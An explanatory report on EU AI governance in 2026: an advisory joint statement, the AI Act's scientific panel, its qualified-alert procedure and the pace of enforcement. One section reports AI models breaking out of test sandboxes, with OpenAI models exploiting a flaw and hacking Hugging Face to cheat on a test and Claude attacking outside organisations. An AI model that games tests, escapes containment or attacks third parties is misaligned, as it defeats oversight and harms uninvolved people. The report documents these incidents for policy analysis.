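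The groups' vocabulary has changed a little since 2018, when the ethics group reserved the word "autonomous" for human beings. The joint statement describes AI systems as "operationally autonomous" and some deployments as "highly autonomous". "Operationally" may preserve the old distinction between acting alone and setting one's own goals. This distinction matters less for safety than for moral responsibility, since a system that acts alone can do damage whoever chose its goals.

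#### Keep the rules strong

In the first of the four recommendations, the groups ask the EU to keep existing law intact, implement and enforce the AI Act and related laws effectively, and resist "external pressures", which the abstract does not specify. The groups also think present guard rails are inadequate. The two positions are consistent if current law is a minimum that the EU should not weaken and should add to as the technology changes.

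They also call safety and security "absolute prerequisites" for developing and deploying AI. They probably mean that commercial or political benefits cannot make up for failing a safety requirement, since elsewhere they support a proportionate approach based on risk. A literal reading would rule out almost all AI, because no complex system is perfectly safe. Someone still has to decide how safe a system must be, because the word "absolute" doesn't set a level.

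#### Match the pace to the danger

The groups say high-risk, highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse deployments need stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards. They do not ask for a general pause, and they say lower-risk applications may move faster.

Autonomy and reversibility are useful additions to the AI Act's approach. The Act's main list of high-risk systems is based on use, such as hiring staff or assessing creditworthiness, so an agent that handles customer complaints isn't an obvious candidate. But if the agent can also move money or delete records without anyone's approval, it is highly autonomous and its actions are hard to undo, so it would warrant more caution under the groups' criteria.

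The recommendation covers the pace of both development and deployment, and development is harder to govern. A regulator can assess what could happen if a proposed use goes wrong, but nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before a developer has trained it. A rule that matches pace to danger therefore requires tests during training and someone with the authority to act on the results.

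#### Build independent capacity to evaluate models

The third recommendation is therefore important. The groups want Europe to be able to evaluate and govern AI "independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop them". This would take more scientific and technical expertise, testing facilities and what they call technological sovereignty, meaning less reliance on foreign suppliers.

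Independence from companies and independence from foreign suppliers are different goals. A company that profits from a model has a conflict of interest and should not be the only one to judge its safety, even if the company is French or German. Dependence on foreign suppliers is a problem because a foreign developer or government might refuse access. An evaluator outside the EU could be independent of AI companies and still leave Europe dependent on a foreign supplier. Europe could also become less dependent on foreign AI by promoting its own companies, and then find it harder to regulate them strictly.

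The EU already has part of this capacity in the AI Act's scientific panel, which first met in person one week after the statement came out (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

#### Learn from failures

Lastly, the groups want a safety system that keeps improving through continuous monitoring, independent evaluations, incident reports and international cooperation. It should use lessons from near misses as well as failures, as in aviation, where pilots report close calls so that investigators can find a fault before it causes a crash.

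The comparison also shows what such a system needs. Pilots report more when they don't fear punishment for an honest mistake, and investigators need access to the flight data. An AI company that reports a near miss may expose itself to fines, lawsuits and bad publicity, and most of the evidence is on its own servers. If the EU relies on voluntary reports, companies with serious problems will probably be the least likely to report them.

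### A different question, and different advisors

The 2026 joint statement is far more cautious than the 2024 opinion. In 2024 the advisors mostly discussed how to get more AI into laboratories, and treated the danger of AI as a matter of misuse. In 2026 they put safety first and singled out systems that act with little supervision. In both texts they were concerned that Europe depends too heavily on AI that others own. To address this, they proposed public computing power for scientists in 2024 and public capacity to test and govern models in 2026.

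Of the seven advisors who endorsed the 2024 opinion, only Ellemers was still in the group in 2026. The subject was also different, the advisors wrote together with ethicists, and AI had advanced a great deal. Any of these changes could explain much of the difference between the 2024 and 2026 advice, so it can't be attributed simply to scientists changing their minds.

The Commission has no duty to reply to the advisors' statement and seems not to have replied formally by early December 2026. It had already moved some way in the same direction. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the Commission joined the leaders of 21 countries in calling for mandatory tests of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and for a possible international oversight body. The advisors' statement therefore gives scientific and ethical backing to a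 position the Commission had partly adopted. A harder test of the statement's influence will be whether the Commission resists pressure to loosen the AI Act.

DG Humana, a small American non-profit that works on technology and human dignity, has published an objection to the last words of the title, asking whose "human agency" the groups want to protect. It could be the agency of the company operating a system, the employee who oversees it, or the person whose case it decides. DG Humana imagines a clerk in a housing office who checks a computer's ranking of 200 applicants in forty minutes, or twelve seconds each. She may change any placement, but she can't see how the system produced it, and the applicants have no say. A human is formally in charge, but nobody in the office can really exercise control.

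DG Humana worked from the abstract and the Commission's news page, so its question applies to the statement's summary and does not show that the groups overlooked the problem. Their earlier texts suggest that both groups had the applicant in mind as well as the clerk. In 2018 the ethics group wanted people to choose whether and how to delegate decisions to machines, and to have redress if AI harmed them. In 2024 the chief scientific advisors asked the Commission to protect individuals and communities "from being driven by AI". The example is still a good test of the "human oversight" that the joint statement recommends, because a regulator could count the clerk's twelve seconds as oversight unless a rule sets how much time and information she must have.

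## The AI Act's scientific panel, 2024 to 2026

The Commission created the chief scientific advisors, the ethics group and the AI expert group on its own authority. Parliament and the Council wrote the AI Act's scientific panel into law in 2024, so the Commission can't abolish it alone. The panel also advises officials who can act on its warnings. The AI Office can question AI companies and test their models, and the Commission can fine the companies.

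Article 68 of the Act requires the Commission to set up the panel and lists its tasks. The panel warns the AI Office about systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm in the EU from the most capable general-purpose models. It also advises on which models belong in that class, helps develop tests and benchmarks, and supports the national authorities that check AI products on their markets. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission expects providers of the most advanced models to address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and loss of control.

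### Sixty experts

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the detailed rules for the panel. The panel can have up to 60 experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths of the experts must be nationals of the EU or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, which apply the EU's single-market rules. Each EU member state and each of these three countries should have at least one expert if a suitable person applies, and none may have more than three. Candidates needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025).

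The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists the 60 people the Commission chose. Forty-nine come from the countries covered by the quota, including all 27 EU member states. The other 11 include two each from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most members work at universities. The best known is probably the Canadian deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at a University of Cambridge centre that studies the future of AI, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

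Experts may not work for an AI provider during their term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. By contrast, companies and their associations held nearly half the seats in the AI expert group. The rule doesn't cover past jobs, and two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. The Commission also has to judge which contracts could affect an expert's independence, for example when the expert's employer tests models for AI companies. It must publish each expert's CV and declaration of interests, including relevant interests of close family, so outsiders can check these judgments, which they couldn't do for the AI expert group.

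The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre run the panel's secretariat. For each task, the Commission consults the chair and can then appoint two contributors and a rapporteur to lead the work. Members can also start work on their own initiative without a department's agreement, which the ethics group needs. But the Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested.

The panel is easy to confuse with two other bodies under the Act, the Advisory Forum and the AI Board. The Advisory Forum has 174 members from industry, civil society and academia, along with EU agencies and standards bodies, and it advises on the whole Act. Its members represent interests, and in November 2026 they elected one co-chair for commercial views and one for non-commercial views, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. On the AI Board, representatives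 of the member states coordinate how they apply the Act. The country holding the Council's rotating presidency chaired the Board's November meeting, but under new rules the members will elect a chair for two years, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

### How a qualified alert works

The panel's strongest instrument is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a general-purpose model. Article 90, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) summarises, lets the panel issue one before it has proof, if it has reason to suspect either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps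 of arithmetic. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as having systemic risk after considering factors such as its training data and number of users.

An alert goes through these steps:

1. One or more members decide to prepare an alert. They can do this at any time.
2. They describe the facts, explain the reasons for concern and give a contact point at the company.
3. A simple majority of the panel's members must approve the alert, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled.
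4. The panel sends the alert to the AI Office through a secure channel, and can later correct or withdraw it.
5. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only when it has received the answer.
6. If the AI Office decides to act, it first informs the AI Board, and the secretariat picks three panel members to advise on the measures. Otherwise it closes the alert.

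The Commission can then request documents, have the model evaluated, or classify it as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as reporting serious incidents. It can also require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

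The AI Office must consider an alert but need not agree with it, which is still more than the chief scientific advisors or the ethics group can expect. The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for company information, but not when it closes an alert. Nor does the secretariat have to publish alerts, though it must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations. The AI Office could therefore dismiss a warning from 31 experts without the public hearing about it.

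The majority vote protects companies from the suspicions of one or two experts. It could also delay the panel in an emergency, because the members have other jobs and live in many countries. The regulation lets the panel write faster voting methods into its rules of procedure, including a silence procedure, in which a proposal usually passes unless members object by a deadline.

### Getting information and testing models

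The panel can't demand anything from a company directly. To request documents for one of the panel's tasks, the rapporteur must first get the support of a third of the members (20 of 60), then show the AI Office that the work is impossible without the documents and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office decides within two weeks, taking trade secrets into account. If it agrees, the Commission can send the request to the company, and only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see the reply.

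This procedure fits poorly with alerts that members start themselves. Only a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat can ask for company information, and these members may not have one. On a literal reading, they would have to ask the secretariat to appoint a rapporteur before they could check their suspicion against the company's records. The AI Office helps run the secretariat, so it would hear of the alert before the panel had voted on it.

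Under Article 92, the Commission may appoint panel members or other independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Before appointing a panel member, it must consider whether the evaluation would compromise any work the member is already doing for the panel and, if so, give that work to someone else.

### What lies outside its reach

The panel works mainly on general-purpose AI models. National authorities can ask for its help with other AI products, such as software for screening job applicants, but the AI Office decides whether each request is necessary and whether the panel has time for it. The panel has no general mandate to advise on AI in schools, science or the labour market.

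The Act excludes military, defence and national security uses of AI. This puts some of the most dangerous uses outside the panel's remit, even if a civilian version of the same technology is within it.

### The first six months

The panel started late. The Commission appointed the experts on 1 June 2026, nearly nine months after applications closed, although the duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. The delay did limited harm because the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under these rules until 2 August 2026, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* explains.

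In July, shortly before that date, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models did this to cheat on the test they were taking, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

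The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. By his account, officials had been very cooperative before August and now expected companies to have their documents ready.

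On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology. They discussed the loss-of-control incidents and two technical developments, monitorability (how well people can follow what a model is doing) and recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better AI systems). Five days later, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

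The panel's first visible contribution was questions for these requests, which the European Commission says the panel has supplied since the special meeting. The AI Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and security. A Commission spokesperson said the office had also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Future of Life Institute).

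The question about all cases is especially useful because a company's voluntary account may leave out breaches that never made the news. The question about the EU matters legally because a risk at EU level is one ground for an alert. The Commission's account doesn't mention a vote by a third of the members, so the panel probably offered its questions informally. That would be quicker than the official procedure, but it would work only if the AI Office wanted the help.

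At the panel's meeting on 23 November, the AI Office reported on its enforcement and invited members to suggest topics. In the afternoon they discussed the scope of their first work in five areas:

- Evaluations
- Cyber risk
- Harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks
- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- Loss of control

Nearly six months after its appointment, the panel was still deciding what most of its work would be. By early December the Commission had not announced any qualified alerts. Given the gap in the publication rules, it might not announce one even if the panel issued it, but the panel also had little reason to issue an alert about the summer's incidents, which the AI Office already knew about. Alerts will matter more when the experts notice something that officials have missed or are reluctant to pursue.

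The Commission had not opened formal investigations either. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that could begin in December or slip to January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

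### Speed and staffing

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President von der Leyen, thinks this is too slow. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports him saying that the Commission's working methods don't suit such fast changes and that enforcement of the Act is "not on the level" he would like. It also summarises a New York Times investigation that found shortages of staff and money, and only about 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit, where Stan had counted 36 in July.

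In an open letter in November, three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell raised a related problem: the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about, for instance, computing power and test results, and to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and market bans where needed.

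Virkkunen has responded that enforcement has begun. She said in Dublin in October that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), she had earlier explained that some providers did not receive the first requests because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

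The Commission can reasonably defend its speed in August, when it sent its first requests within three weeks of gaining its powers. Its pace in the autumn is harder to defend, because officials were still reading replies more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Some of the caution may be political. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Euronews (*EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026) that the US administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests, as it had with the EU's rules on digital markets.

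The criticism about staff is stronger, and the panel only partly answers it. Its sixty outside experts outnumber the unit they assist, and many know these models better than most officials could. But they advise part-time, and AI Office staff still have to read the companies' replies, run the tests and defend the decisions in court. More advice can add to that work, because officials must process each alert and request for information within two weeks.

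### Models still in testing

There was also a legal dispute over whether the AI Office could act on the summer's incidents. Both breaches happened during tests, and the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers whom Euronews consulted therefore doubted that the Office could act.

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 of the Act gives this argument some support, because it requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "development" as well as from sale and use. OpenAI and Anthropic sell such models in the EU, so they already have this duty for those models. The argument is much weaker for a model that a company has never released.

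Another argument against applying the exemption looks less promising. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agent did reach Hugging Face's servers. But the Act uses "testing in real-world conditions" to mean planned trials outside the laboratory, and the agent's escape from a laboratory test was not planned. A court may have to decide whether the exemption applies.

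The outcome will determine how useful the panel can be before a model's release, when a warning could prevent the most harm. If the lawyers are right, panel members could identify a dangerous model in a company's laboratory and persuade 31 colleagues to send an alert, but the AI Office could not act until the company put the model on the market.
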